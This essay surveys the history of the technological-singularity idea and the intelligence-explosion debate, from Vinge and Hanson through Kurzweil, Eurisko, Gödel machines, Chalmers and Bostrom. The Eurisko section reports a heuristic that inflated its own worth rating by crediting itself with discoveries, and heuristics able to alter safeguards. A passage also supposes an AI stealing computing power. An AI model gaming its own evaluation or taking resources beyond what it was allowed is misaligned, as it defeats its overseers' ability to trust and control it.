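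Yudkowsky remained confident, but his dates varied. The opening that Papworth copied has computers matching the brain in 2021, while the passage Hanson quoted gives a date of around 2035. He also changed his mind about chip design. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, written in 2008, he guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten an 18-month doubling time by only about a month.

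### The 1998 symposium

That exchange was part of a debate Hanson organized about Vinge's idea. Hanson wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that people rarely examined any one point for long. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

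Nick Bostrom found three separate claims in Vinge's writing: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came afterwards. If only the last turned out false, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether Vinge had been wrong about what it was like. Bostrom wanted to drop unpredictability from the definition, because if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well.

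Good had assumed, without saying so, that each improvement makes the next at least as easy to find. Hanson questioned this because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. For example, students learn how to learn, but schooling doesn't make their productivity explode. He also argued that a one-time increase in the speed of thought lowers the cost of some kinds of production once, which raises output but doesn't by itself make it grow faster from then on.

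He was equally unconvinced by Vinge's comparison of people facing superhumans to goldfish facing people. A goldfish can't understand people because it can't think abstractly at all. Since people can think abstractly, they should be able to grasp at least the general nature of a greater mind if someone explained it in enough detail.

Vinge answered by reducing his idea to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring kinds of progress that people would find harder to understand than past advances. He still had an intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument and increasingly saw the appeal of Hanson's view. He suggested that a superhuman might be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

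He also agreed that the word "singularity" wrongly suggested that something would become infinite. He had meant a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it, as in general relativity. He explained why he still preferred "singularity" to "horizon" in a message that Hanson forwarded to the list. "Horizon" sounded like the technological changes of the past, to which people had adapted, and he expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

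In one of his replies, Vinge proposed judging whether the Singularity was coming by how people built large software systems. If they kept to deterministic software engineering, he would bet on a future without a singularity, in which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power and each large system ends in a fiasco. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods, he thought the Singularity was probably coming, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described as animals. Neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of programming line by line, began to take over AI research in 2012. His forecast about methods was good, but it leaves open whether such systems lead to superhuman ones.

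In a message headed *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Hanson complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Vinge had dramatic opinions on how soon and how fast these changes would come, but they weren't part of his concept. The concept included only a superhuman level of intelligence and a modest limit on predicting what would follow. This was less exciting than the 1983 idea of a wall that blocked prediction, but easier to defend.

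### Kurzweil's curve and the year 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from trends. In a 2001 essay he proposed a "law of accelerating returns", which covers biological evolution as well as technology. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, which speed up the next stage. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into improving it. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but a new one replaces it and growth continues.

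Sandberg sets out the equations. Let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed at which technology improves:

V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. More knowledge means faster improvement, which means more knowledge, and W grows exponentially at the rate c₁c₂. Kurzweil then multiplies the growth of knowledge by the resources available for computing, N, which he assumes grow exponentially on their own:

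dW/dt = c·N(t)·W

Now the percentage growth rate of W rises exponentially, so W is a double exponential. According to Kurzweil, computing power doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year at the end. A double exponential soon grows far larger than any ordinary exponential, but it is also finite on every date.

Sandberg asks why resources should grow independently of knowledge. If knowledge makes the world richer, and a richer world buys more computers, N should rise with W. Setting N proportional to W makes dW/dt proportional to W², so W becomes infinite in a finite time. The roboticist Hans Moravec built several models of this kind, in which computers drive the growth of knowledge and knowledge becomes infinite. Kurzweil replied that he found an exponent above 1 hard to justify, and that infinite information was unlikely enough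 to rule out such growth for now. His doubt about infinite information is reasonable, but Sandberg points out that a model can fit present growth well and fail only near its singularity.

Kurzweil's curves do not contain a singular point, because an exponential has the same shape everywhere. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in every decade, whether it is the 1950s or the 2040s. The choice of axes determines where the line seems to bend. It seems to lie flat for decades and then shoot up around 2040 if the graph ends in 2045, or around 2020 if the graph ends in 2025.

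In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, using as his threshold the point when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He put the human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 10²⁶ for ten billion people. He projected that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and that the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough to buy a billion times that capacity.

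Kurzweil chose the factor of a billion by judging what would count as a profound change. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a threshold of a million would move the date to about 2035, and a threshold of a trillion to about 2055. The calculation also covers only the number of operations. To argue that software would exist to turn them into intelligence, Kurzweil relied on separate arguments about scanning and imitating the brain.

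Kurzweil's 2005 book, as quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, defines the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition is about the rate of change, which Kurzweil measures by its effect on people. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept the date of 2045 but emphasized the level of intelligence reached, with people merging with AI and multiplying their intelligence millions of times.

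His historical evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, collected turning points in the history of life and technology. According to Sandberg, Modis found that an S-shaped curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major change was doubling every decade. The lower half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so data from before the midpoint can hardly distinguish the two. The lists of turning points are also biased, because people remember more events from recent times and find them more dramatic.

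### Hanson's jumps between growth modes

Hanson used the word for a sudden change in the growth rate of the economy. In 1998 he suggested two versions, with different dates. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes one based on investment. Normally, people's impatience to consume limits how much they save. If technology offered high enough returns, they would save so much that only the world's total wealth would limit investment, and the economy would grow far faster. If past trends continued, that change would come about a century and a half after 1998.

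The better-known version comes from history. Hanson took estimates of world output over the past two million years and found that three periods of exponential growth fitted them well, and better than a hyperbola did. Sandberg gives the time that output took to double in each:

- hunting: 224,000 years
- farming: 909 years
- industry: 6.3 years

Growth was roughly steady within each period, and the change from one period to the next took less time than the economy had previously taken to double. Farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and industry then multiplied that rate by about 140. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days. In a 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, Hanson used a slower growth rate for the present economy, with a doubling about every 15 years, and still expected doubling times measured in weeks in the next period. If each period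 lasts about the same number of doublings, the next jump should come in the twenty-first century.

Two past jumps are little basis for a forecast, and the figure for industry is itself partly an extrapolation. Doubling every 6.3 years means growing by 11.6% a year, a rate the world economy has never reached but at which the fitted curve would eventually settle.

Hanson did propose a mechanism for faster growth, though. Computers at first make skilled workers more valuable, but machines replace those workers once they can do the same jobs cheaply enough. Factories can make machine workers as fast as customers want them, whereas a person takes about twenty years to grow up. In his model, growth becomes at least ten times as fast and the economy doubles in months. Simulations of individual human brains would have a similar effect, since anyone with enough hardware could copy a skilled worker.

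Hanson's singularity is a rate of economic growth, and copying alone can cause it. No machine in his model has to design a better machine, and technical progress doesn't speed up as the economy does. According to Sandberg, Hanson's is also the only model in the survey with more than one past singularity, the rise of farming and the rise of industry.

### Three schools and nine meanings

By the mid-2000s, people were using "singularity" for all of these ideas. Yudkowsky tried to separate them in September 2007, in an essay for the organization that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He described three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

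- *Accelerating change*, the school of Kurzweil. Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which allow people to predict when new technologies will arrive.
- *Event horizon*, the school of Vinge. Minds greater than human ones will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a greater mind requires being as smart as it is.
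- *Intelligence explosion*, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that the loop has a gain above 1 and rushes up to superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

Someone who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts both of the other strong claims, because they are trying to predict what greater minds will do and assuming that progress will keep its old pace when researchers run at the speed of transistors. The conflict over pace is a factual disagreement about whether the curve changes shape when machines take over research.

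The conflict over prediction is easier to resolve. Yudkowsky used the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves only an equally strong player could foresee. But a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Similarly, people might forecast that superintelligence will arrive quickly without knowing what it will do. This conflicts only with the claim that the future is *absolutely* unpredictable, and Vinge had made a weaker claim in 1998.

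Yudkowsky had little patience with definitions that led to no conclusion. An old Extropian FAQ had defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. He asked what would make that moment interesting, apart from the definition. This meaning, the *inflexion point*, is one of the nine that Sandberg lists. Most of them fit the division into causes, rates, levels and limits on prediction:

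- Two are causes. In *self-improving technology*, better technology helps people develop more of it, and in an *intelligence explosion*, smarter systems make themselves smarter still.
- Three are rates. They are *accelerating change*, the *inflexion point* and *infinite progress*, which is the mathematical singularity.
- The *emergence of superintelligence* is a level.
- The *prediction horizon* is a limit.

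The remaining two do not fit well. A *phase transition* is a shift to a new form of organization, as when single cells joined to form animals. A *complexity disaster* is a crisis that occurs when society becomes too interconnected to stay stable. Both describe a change in kind, which could be fast or slow and need not involve machine intelligence.

Whether a singularity has already happened can depend on the definition. D. J. LePoire, whom Sandberg cites, fitted an S-curve to the history of physics and found its midpoint in 1925, so by the inflexion-point definition physics had its singularity then. Sandberg also found hardly anyone who believed in infinite progress, so critics who dismiss the singularity because nothing physical becomes infinite are arguing against a view that few people hold.

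He also argued that long historical records of population, output or inventions can bear on whether change is accelerating, but can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Those two ideas depend on a kind of mind that did not exist in the period the records cover.

### Three imagined worlds

The definitions are easier to tell apart in worlds that have some of the features of a singularity and lack others.

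In the first, technology and the economy grow by 3% a year for centuries, and nobody builds advanced AI. In the second, engineers slowly build a single, very expensive superintelligent machine without help from AI, and its owners do not let it work on AI research. In the third, AI systems speed up AI research, but each unit of improvement brings only half a unit in the next round, and progress fades before AI reaches the human level.

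| Definition | What it names | Date given | Steady growth, no advanced AI | Superintelligence built by people | AI speeds up AI research, returns fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Level, with a limit on prediction | 2005–2030 | No | Yes | No |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Cause, leading to an infinite rate | Four years after AI matches engineers | No | No | No |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Rate, dated by a threshold | 2045 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
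| Hanson, 2008 | Rate (a sudden jump) | This century | No | Only if growth jumps | Only if growth jumps |
| Intelligence explosion, strong claim of 2007 | Cause | None | No | No | No |
| Self-improving technology, in Sandberg's list | Cause | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With steady growth, output rises about nineteenfold in a century. Such a world might eventually pass Kurzweil's threshold for computing, because the threshold is based on the number of calculations rather than what machines can do with them. But his definition also requires change fast enough to transform human life, and he doesn't specify how fast that is. Vinge would have said this world had a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

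A superintelligent machine built by people would meet Vinge's definition immediately, even if life outside the laboratory did not change. Hanson's definition depends on economic growth, which one expensive machine may hardly affect, though a million cheap copies of a human-level worker could produce the jump he describes. Yudkowsky's loop of self-improvement would not yet have started, though his argument suggests that the machine's owners would find it hard to prevent.

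The fading-returns world is a difficult case for anyone who equates the singularity with AI-accelerated AI development. It has recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, and its researchers end up making twice the progress they would have made alone, but "self-improving technology" is the only definition in the table that clearly covers it. That definition also covers the other two worlds, as long as ordinary tools help people make better tools, and it would have covered the work of chip designers in 1998.

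### The movement and its names

Different institutions adopted these different meanings under the same name. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its website, as Sandberg quotes it, defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", which is the level Vinge used. But Yudkowsky's work there was mostly about the feedback loop and its dangers.

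In 2006 the institute helped organize the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University, with Kurzweil as the headliner. The Summit became a yearly event that brought together advocates of all three schools. It attracted publicity and donors for the institute, but it also made the confusion that Yudkowsky complained about in 2007 harder to avoid.

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize competitions, started Singularity University in 2008. The unaccredited school offered courses to students and business executives on exponentially improving technologies and the industries they might disrupt. Transpolitica separates this business use of "singularity" from Kurzweil's larger claim that every part of human life will change at once. A company can prepare for cheaper solar panels or gene sequencing without believing that machines will surpass people.

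In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the Summit from the institute, which agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. That year it published *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a report on how much further improvement a mind gets from investing in its own improvement.

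That community did not drop the word "Singularity" at once. The *FAI FAQ draft*, written for newcomers, still opens with the question of what the Singularity is, then gives Yudkowsky's three meanings and refers readers to Sandberg for the rest. But it lists the intelligence explosion first, and LessWrong likewise names that meaning as the site's main focus.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained that he had dropped the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses and it had picked up "techno-utopian connotations" with a religious flavour. Most of these senses and connotations had nothing to do with his argument. He used "superintelligence", "takeoff" or "intelligence explosion" instead, depending on which he meant.

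## The argument over programs that rewrite themselves, 2000–2024

In the 2000s, most writers who argued about an intelligence explosion imagined a single program that improves its own code. A program can change its code in seconds, so if each change made it better at finding the next one, improvements could follow one another with very little delay. Nobody had a program that could keep improving itself this way, so both sides argued from a few unusual AI projects, from evolution and economic history, and from general principles about design.

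### Seed AI

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) uses the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself.

He thought people would first have to build a complete but feeble general intelligence from many subsystems that work together, not a simple program that would grow into a mind. At first it could understand only small parts of itself, and programmers would have to give it a clear measure of how well each part performed and do nearly all the other work. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

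LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits Yudkowsky with the term but defines it more narrowly, as a general AI that starts from minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code without human intervention, which is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense from the beginning. In the 2002 account, self-improvement starts in the broad sense, with programmers in charge, and the AI takes over later if it gets good enough.

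A program that learns better chess openings gets better at chess. If it also finds a better way to learn, it gets better at improving. Yudkowsky generalizes this distinction by dividing a process into an improver and the content it works on. In a *weakly* self-improving process, the content builds on itself while the improver stays the same. His example is human culture, which has grown exponentially because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, although human brains have hardly changed. In a *strongly* self-improving process, better content also makes the improver more intelligent.

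A strong process isn't necessarily fast. If an AI has rewritten only a few small components, a gain in its intelligence lets it improve only those components again, which adds very little compared with the programmers' own work. Yudkowsky thought the exponential growth of culture was no guide to such a process, which might be slower than exponential early on and faster later. He also ranked the kinds of understanding it would need. The lowest stage is an optimizing compiler, which makes code run faster without changing its method. The next is a program that understands the purpose of a piece of code well enough to replace its method with another that does the same job. He thought no AI of 2002 could do this unaided.

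Yampolskiy (2015) later sorted software along similar lines in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Some programs modify themselves without improving, and others tune themselves within a fixed design. He reserved "recursive" for software that can repeatedly replace its own methods, including its method of improvement.

### Eurisko

Lenat's Eurisko, conceived in 1976, was an early attempt to build a program that got better at improving. It grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function. AM rediscovered arithmetic, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

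Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of good ideas among AM's new concepts later fell from 62.5% to under 10%. AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, so it was still using the ones Lenat had written for sets, which were a poor guide to the numbers it was now exploring.

Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), describes his solution, which was to treat heuristics as concepts too. Each concept was a record with labelled slots for such things as its definition, its class and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The program kept lists of tasks, picked a promising one, applied the relevant heuristics and recorded what happened. Because a heuristic was now a record like any other, one heuristic could modify another. In one run:

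1. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so another heuristic proposed making it more general.
2. Eurisko did so by changing an "and" to an "or" in the test for when H12 might be relevant.
3. The new version passed that test much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it.
4. Eurisko then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It tried them out cautiously, and two survived in some form.

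The fourth step is a small piece of strong self-improvement, because it changed how the program would look for heuristics in future.

Eurisko became famous through Traveller, a science fiction war game. In the game's national tournament, each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of warships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rules by hand, along with a conventional design of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle, compared the winner with the loser, and turned the differences into design rules that guided the next alterations. After some 10,000 battles and 1,300 hours of computing, it had arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, this fleet lost about fifty ships while destroying all twenty of its opponent's.

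It won in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982, this time mostly with fast ships that had no armour. According to Johnson, the organizers told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, and he stayed away.

The second win is better evidence than the first that the program had learned how to improve. The organizers announced the final rules only about a week beforehand, which Lenat said would have been too little time in 1981. But Eurisko could reuse general heuristics from that year, such as the rule that the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme.

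Lenat was still part of the loop. Each morning he went over the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win. Eurisko mostly found loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100 people, which was still enough to run the ship.

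Eurisko was worse at rewriting itself than at designing fleets. Lenat had stored its control code in a form the program could modify, but every such change produced bugs. One new heuristic earned a nearly maximal worth rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Another recommended deleting all machine-invented heuristics, but it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted. Heuristics could alter any safeguard Lenat might write, so he finally put a small part of the code beyond the program's reach.

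Lenat first attributed the difficulty to representation. AM had made small changes to short pieces of Lisp, a programming language closely related to mathematics, and the result was often another meaningful mathematical concept. A heuristic could run to more than a page of Lisp, and a small change nearly always ruined it. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, admit that learning new heuristics was much harder than it first seemed. Lenat spent years dividing heuristics into smaller slots, until a typical piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3 and changes to it began to work again. But a new field needs new kinds of slots, and Eurisko rarely invented those itself.

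Ken Haase, who rebuilt parts of both programs at MIT, found another obstacle. He argues in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that a discovery program halts unless it can use each new concept to build the next. The rule that had taken AM from sets to numbers could not be applied to its own results. It recognized only a few simple changes to lists, and the numbers it produced had no internal structure for it to work on, so AM used it only once.

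Eurisko's results in mathematics were modest. In about 500 hours, it evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were useful heuristics, but none was powerful in set theory or number theory. In terms of loop gain, Eurisko did improve itself, but those improvements led to too few further improvements to keep the process going.

By the end of the 1980s, Lenat thought the major bottleneck was the lack of a large store of common-sense knowledge, as he wrote in *When Will Machines Learn?*. He was building such a store by hand in a project called Cyc. *Lenat's creativity* (1993) reports his conclusion that both AM and Eurisko ultimately fail as creative discovery systems. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had dismissed Eurisko too quickly as a failed hypothesis when they could have reused its self-modifying heuristics, although he allowed that Lenat's results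 might have been mildly exaggerated.

### The Gödel machine

Eurisko tried out changes and kept the ones that seemed to work. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter rule in 2003. Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. It works like this:

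1. A programmer supplies a first problem solver, which may be a poor one, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect in future.
2. The programmer adds axioms describing the hardware, whatever is known about the environment, and the program's own code.
3. Part of the program systematically generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs about them.
4. The machine makes a rewrite once it has proved that doing so now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is and continuing to search.

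The comparison in the fourth step makes the design clever. If the machine leaves its code alone, it may find a better rewrite later, and the proof has to account for that chance. A proof that the machine should switch now therefore also proves that it shouldn't wait for another rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck at a local maximum, a design better than its neighbours but worse than one further away. According to *2006* (2007), an overview of the history of AI, this holds even for rewrites that destroy the part of the program that searches for proofs.

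The guarantee holds only if the axioms are true and the utility function is the right one, and it covers only what the machine can prove. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may be unable to prove that some useful rewrites are useful. Schmidhuber responds in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans won't find one either. This is right about rewrites that humans could justify by such a proof, but programmers usually improve software without one, by running two versions and keeping the better.

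Proofs of this kind are also very hard to find. To prove that a change to a robot's software will earn the robot more reward on average, the machine needs an exact description of how the world responds to the robot, and must reason about billions of steps of computation. Schmidhuber's search method is optimal only up to a constant factor, which can be too large for any real computer. The machine could shrink that factor by rewriting its search, but it would first have to use the slow version to find a proof that justifies the rewrite. Two decades after the proposal, nobody had built a Gödel machine that improved itself on a practical problem. The self-modifying agents of the 2020s test their changes instead of proving them useful.

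Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further problem in 2013. Suppose a program that acts only on proofs is building a successor that does the same, and tries to prove in advance that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb rules this out if both use the same axioms, because a consistent theory strong enough for this kind of reasoning can't prove that everything provable in it is true. The program could still prove this of a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

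### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion at length in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" was their word for a sudden explosion in a single AI's abilities.

Yudkowsky thought that one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world by finding a better cognitive architecture, the basic design of how a mind learns and reasons. Human and chimpanzee brains are built on much the same plan, yet only humans have science and cities. An AI that could redesign its own architecture might make several jumps as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans while its competitors were still making their first. It would not need to trade with them, because its most valuable discoveries would be about itself.

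Hanson thought that most of what makes a mind capable is content, the enormous stock of facts, skills and methods that people have accumulated, and that no single project can produce more than a small part of it. Firms buy content from one another, copy it and hire people who know it, so gains spread. Hanson imagined a company whose tools were so good at improving tools that it expected to take over the world, and he asked why investors should believe it. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, who had hoped his laboratory's tools would help its members build still better ones. Many of Engelbart's inventions succeeded, but his laboratory didn't outgrow the industry.

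Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was weak because his tools never changed the brains of the people using them. Hanson could say the same of every case in economic history, since none included an improver that could redesign itself. But that left Yudkowsky with little direct evidence for the strong loop, and his best precedent was Eurisko. He said its improvements had not set off enough further ones. Hanson preferred Lenat's own lesson, that the program knew too little.

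Hanson expected the economy to double in weeks or months once machines could replace workers, with the growth spread across many firms. Yudkowsky later attributed to him the view that no single AI would matter much in an economy of seven billion people, so most progress in AI would come from the world as a whole, even after machines matched human beings. Yudkowsky cautioned that Hanson had not confirmed this summary.

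AI systems built since then give both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. In 2017 the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and, after three days of training, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as a victory for architecture over content. Hanson answered that Go is one small field with fixed rules. Large language models later learned from large amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. But developers trained them with one general method and did not assemble them from thousands of modules bought from other firms. Several companies also stayed close behind the leader, as Hanson would have expected, although none of their systems could redesign its own architecture unaided.

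### From AI to AI++

David Chalmers tried to turn the intelligence explosion into an argument whose premises people could examine one at a time. In *The Singularity* (2010), AI means a machine at least as intelligent as a human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
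2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, so the argument doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff.

A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A war or natural disaster could do so. People might also decide against building such machines, or prevent others from building them. Allowing for defeaters doesn't make the argument trivial, because a lack of ability doesn't count as one. If better minds turned out to be too hard for any machine to design, the third premise would be false.

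Chalmers supports the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level minds, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't adjust it to have a child far cleverer than anyone alive. Programming and machine learning probably are extendible. If people create AI with one of these methods, improving the method should produce AI+.

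The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis. As Yudkowsky quotes it, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each AI can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence is more than ten times its starting level after 25 generations and more than a hundred times after 49. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine still builds a better one, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

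This supplies the premise that Good left unstated. Chalmers also avoids relying on a single scale of intelligence. His argument needs only some capacity that helps in designing systems with more of that capacity, provided that gains in it come with gains in other abilities people care about.

His evidence for proportionality is thin. He observes that small differences in design ability can have large effects, since Turing helped to invent the computer and an average person would have invented nothing comparable. But Turing worked when the field was new, and we can't infer from this one comparison how much a machine well beyond Turing would gain from being 10% cleverer still. J. S. Hall had similarly argued about self-improving AI that even if people can create a mind equal to their own, and that mind can do the same, it doesn't follow that either can improve itself without limit.

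### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the question in the form of an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the optimisation power at first. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system starts to contribute more than they do.

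Let I be the system's intelligence, equal to 1 at the crossover, and let R be its recalcitrance. Suppose that from then on the system does all the work and that its optimisation power equals its intelligence. Then

dI/dt = I/R

If recalcitrance is constant at R = 1 and time is measured in years, then dI/dt = I. The solution, I = e^t, grows exponentially but remains finite at every date.

If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1/I, then dI/dt = I², whose solution is I = 1/(1 − t). Intelligence becomes infinite after one year, which is the finite-time singularity of the p = 2 equation.

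Falling recalcitrance doesn't always produce a singularity. If R fell to a tenth of its original value and stayed there, growth would become exponential again, at ten times the original rate. If R rose in proportion to I, the two would cancel and intelligence would increase at a constant rate.

Since recalcitrance is defined as the ratio of effort to progress, the equation is true by definition. A forecast needs an independent reason to expect recalcitrance to rise or fall. Bostrom gave several reasons to expect it to be low around the human level. Developers might be missing a single insight, and a system that had just learned to read well could absorb much of the world's written knowledge. It could also run on more computers. He concluded that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. But a system can absorb that knowledge only once, and a one-time gain like this could take it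 far past the human level without making the next improvement any easier. The singular case requires recalcitrance to keep falling at every level.

### Whether each step gets harder

Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that a "complexity brake" slows scientific progress as understanding deepens. As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialized knowledge to explain it, and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves thought that human-level software would require a detailed understanding of human thought, which faster computers could not supply.

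Kurzweil, their main target, replied that the brain's design must be simpler than the brain looks, because the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes after compression and the brain repeats the same patterns many times. But scientists might still need a long time to understand the genome's instructions for growing a brain, however short they are. Engineers avoided this problem by training neural networks on data, which let them build systems with many human skills without first learning how the brain produces them. This removes the brake that Allen and Greaves described in neuroscience, but research on neural networks might also get harder as it advances.

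The philosopher David Thorstad makes this more general argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He notes that a sustained acceleration in intelligence would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs correspondingly strong evidence. In many fields, including hardware, researchers have had to put in more and more effort to keep progress steady, because they find the easy ideas first. He adds that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in what computers can do. Chess programs, for example, needed exponentially more computing power to gain Elo points at a steady rate, though this example is ambiguous because Elo is a logarithmic scale.

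In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky had already described an extreme version of this view, which he called the "intelligence fizzle". If w units of thought yield only the natural logarithm of w in units of improvement, a million units yield about 13.8. Reinvesting these gives the AI 1,000,013.8 units to work with, which raises its return by about one part in a million, so the feedback loop exists but produces almost no gain.

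Yudkowsky replied with an argument from evolution. If intelligence got exponentially harder to improve, natural selection should have needed far longer for each later step in human ancestry. But it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It also fits badly with his 2002 paper, where he wrote that each advance in language and intelligence tended to increase the selection pressure for more. If the pressure was rising, the later steps could have been much harder and still taken no longer. The argument is a reason to doubt the logarithmic case, but it doesn't establish a gain above 1.

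Thorstad's second main objection is that one slow component can hold up a whole process. Suppose AI makes 90% of research work a thousand times as fast and leaves the other 10% unchanged, perhaps because it consists of waiting for experiments. Research as a whole then becomes slightly less than ten times as fast, and speeding up the AI further hardly helps.

Yudkowsky replies to such objections that an intelligent system looks for ways around an obstacle. An engineer can stop a nuclear reaction by inserting a rod that absorbs neutrons, and the uranium won't try to push it out. But an AI short of computing power could buy more, steal it, or find a method that needs less. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that the division of work would stay the same, since an AI might replace some of the slow experiments with simulations. It can't replace all of them, however, unless it already knows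 enough to make the simulations accurate. How much research can be reorganized this way is an empirical question.

### A mind and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, raised a different kind of objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so it can't be increased in isolation by improving the brain. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not keep the animal alive for long. People with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things, which suggested to him that circumstances limit them more than brainpower does. In his view, most of what people can do comes from books, tools and institutions created by other people.

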